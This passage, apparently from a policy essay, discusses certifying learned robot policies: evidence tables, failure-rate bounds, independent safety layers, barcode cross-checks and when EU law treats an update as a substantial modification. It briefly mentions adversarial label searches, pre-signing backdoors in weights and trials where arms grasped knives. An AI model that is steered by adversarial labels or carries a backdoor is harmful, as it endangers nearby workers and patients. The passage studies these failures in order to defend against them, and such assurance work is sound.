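| The policy handles the site's normal boxes | Rollouts with randomly chosen boxes and lighting | Rare boxes and conditions that appear only in some seasons |
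| Labels up to 10 centimetres wide don't cause dangerous movements | Label search on the installed weights; physical trials of the worst labels | Labels that the search didn't find |
| Nobody can change the weights or limits unnoticed | Penetration test, signed updates, logs | Backdoors that were present before signing |
| The claims remain true after an update | Regression tests on the installed version | Failures that no existing test covers |

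The fourth claim is the weakest because one new label can disprove it, however many attempts have failed before. The overall argument shouldn't depend on it. If the claim is false, the position limit still protects people on the workers' side, and the scanner and the force limit have to protect anyone who reaches into the box. Assuming each claim in the table is false in turn is a good way to find protection that is documented but missing in practice.

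A safety argument can also become a collection of favourable evidence, because the people who write it usually want the robot to ship. A reviewer should be free to run new attacks, and the team should include failed tests in the argument and explain what it changed as a result.

Some companies that run inspection schemes have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab and also sells computers and software for robots. Its engineers may know the technology better than anyone else, but a buyer should still ask who chose the pass criteria and whether the inspection covered the exact policy that will run on site.

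### Certifying a failure rate

A performance claim could be that an arm makes no more than one dangerous movement in a million hours of operation. For comparison, ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related controls, has a widely used level ("performance level d") that requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

As with trials, the 95% upper bound after $T$ hours without a dangerous movement is about $3/T$, if these movements occur independently at a constant rate. Showing a rate below one in a million hours therefore takes about three million hours, or eight and a half years with forty arms running day and night. If the developer replaces the policy every month, each version collects only about 29,000 hours on those arms, which supports a bound of about one in 10,000 hours, a hundred times higher than the target.

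To prove that a conventional safety controller is reliable, engineers normally use the known failure rates of its parts, add redundancy and show how it detects faults. Nobody has comparable component data for a neural network, so a developer who wants to use one as a safety function has to rely much more on testing.

A certificate should report the failure rate in everyday use separately from the results of the adversarial search, and identify the weights, cameras, tasks and speed it covers. A performance claim is still useful for frequent, less severe harm, such as dropped boxes, because supporting it takes far fewer trials than a claim about rare, severe harm.

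### Whether a safety layer is enough

The main dispute is over how much of the robot an assessor has to understand. One approach is to certify an independent safety layer that limits speed, force and position, and to show that this layer keeps the robot safe whatever the policy commands.

The layer is small enough for an assessor to examine, and it doesn't change when the policy does. The Machinery Regulation and the industrial standards already take this approach in practice.

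The objection is that such a layer can allow some harmful actions. A hospital robot could give a patient the wrong medicine while moving slowly, applying little force and staying in its permitted area, and it would pass every check. The arms that grasped knives in the *RedVLA* trials are a less dramatic example. A force limit might have reduced the damage, but it couldn't have detected the mistake.

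In many cases, a second independent check can turn the question of meaning into something measurable. The hospital robot could scan the barcode on the package and the patient's wristband and compare both with the prescription before it lets go. If the policy picks the wrong package once in 1,000 deliveries and the barcode check misses one wrong package in 10,000, the combined rate is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7},$$

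or one in ten million, provided that the two errors are independent. They may not be. If the policy and the barcode check use the same camera, one misleading sticker might affect both. The check also can't detect a package that somebody filled with the wrong tablets.

This solution works when someone can list the permitted actions in advance. That is often possible in a warehouse or hospital pharmacy, but not for a household robot that accepts any spoken request. For example, bleach is safe in a laundry cupboard but dangerous in a drinking glass, and no short list of rules covers all such cases. A second AI model could check the planned action, but it would need testing too and might share the policy's weaknesses.

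The case for certifying the safety layer is strong for robots with a narrow task, as long as the assessor also asks which harms the layer can't detect. Open-ended robots need the layer too, but it isn't sufficient. Their safety argument must also cover the policy's decisions, and current methods can support only modest claims about those. Until the methods improve, manufacturers could limit open-ended robots to objects and tasks for which a mistake does little harm.

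### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess it again. A software change can count, but it has to meet all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
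- It makes new guards or protective devices necessary that require changes to the safety control system, or it requires extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Applied to learned policies, the definition would probably give these results:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer releases a planned update with the same tasks and limits | No |
| The site retrains the policy on damp boxes, and the existing protection is still adequate | Probably not |
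| The site lets the arm handle open blades and has to connect a new guard to the safety controller | Yes, if the manufacturer did not plan for it |
| The site installs a policy from another supplier, and the existing protection is still adequate | Probably not |
| A retrained hospital robot confuses two medicines more often | Probably not, because no guard would prevent it |

The last row shows a weakness in the law. The definition suits machines that injure people by crushing or cutting them, where added risk usually calls for more guards. An update that makes a policy more dangerous in a way no guard addresses may fall outside the definition. The dispute over the safety layer therefore also affects updates. If the layer covers every serious hazard, a new policy has little effect on safety, but if safety depends on the policy's decisions, every new set of weights is potentially a different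 product.

A change that isn't substantial can still cause an injury, so the regression tests remain necessary. The manufacturer must also keep its declaration of conformity up to date. A site that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer from the start, and it can't pass the manufacturer's responsibility to the developer of a public base model.

If a notified body has approved the design of a learned safety function, the manufacturer has to tell it about changes that may affect compliance and get further approval. Monthly retraining would therefore be slow and expensive. Manufacturers that expect frequent updates should describe them in the original assessment, including which data they may add, which limits stay fixed and which tests every new version has to pass.

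Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the test is instead whether a change affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. A new policy could therefore need a fresh cybersecurity assessment even if it requires no new guard, for example because it moves part of the computation to a cloud server.

For products that stay under the AI Act's full rules, such as some medical robots, the Omnibus may discourage manufacturers from repairing known weaknesses in their policies. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before 2 August 2028, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties, but a significant design change ends this exemption. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts as such a change. Regulators could reduce the disincentive by stating that a documented safety repair,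 with regression tests and no new tasks, doesn't end the exemption.
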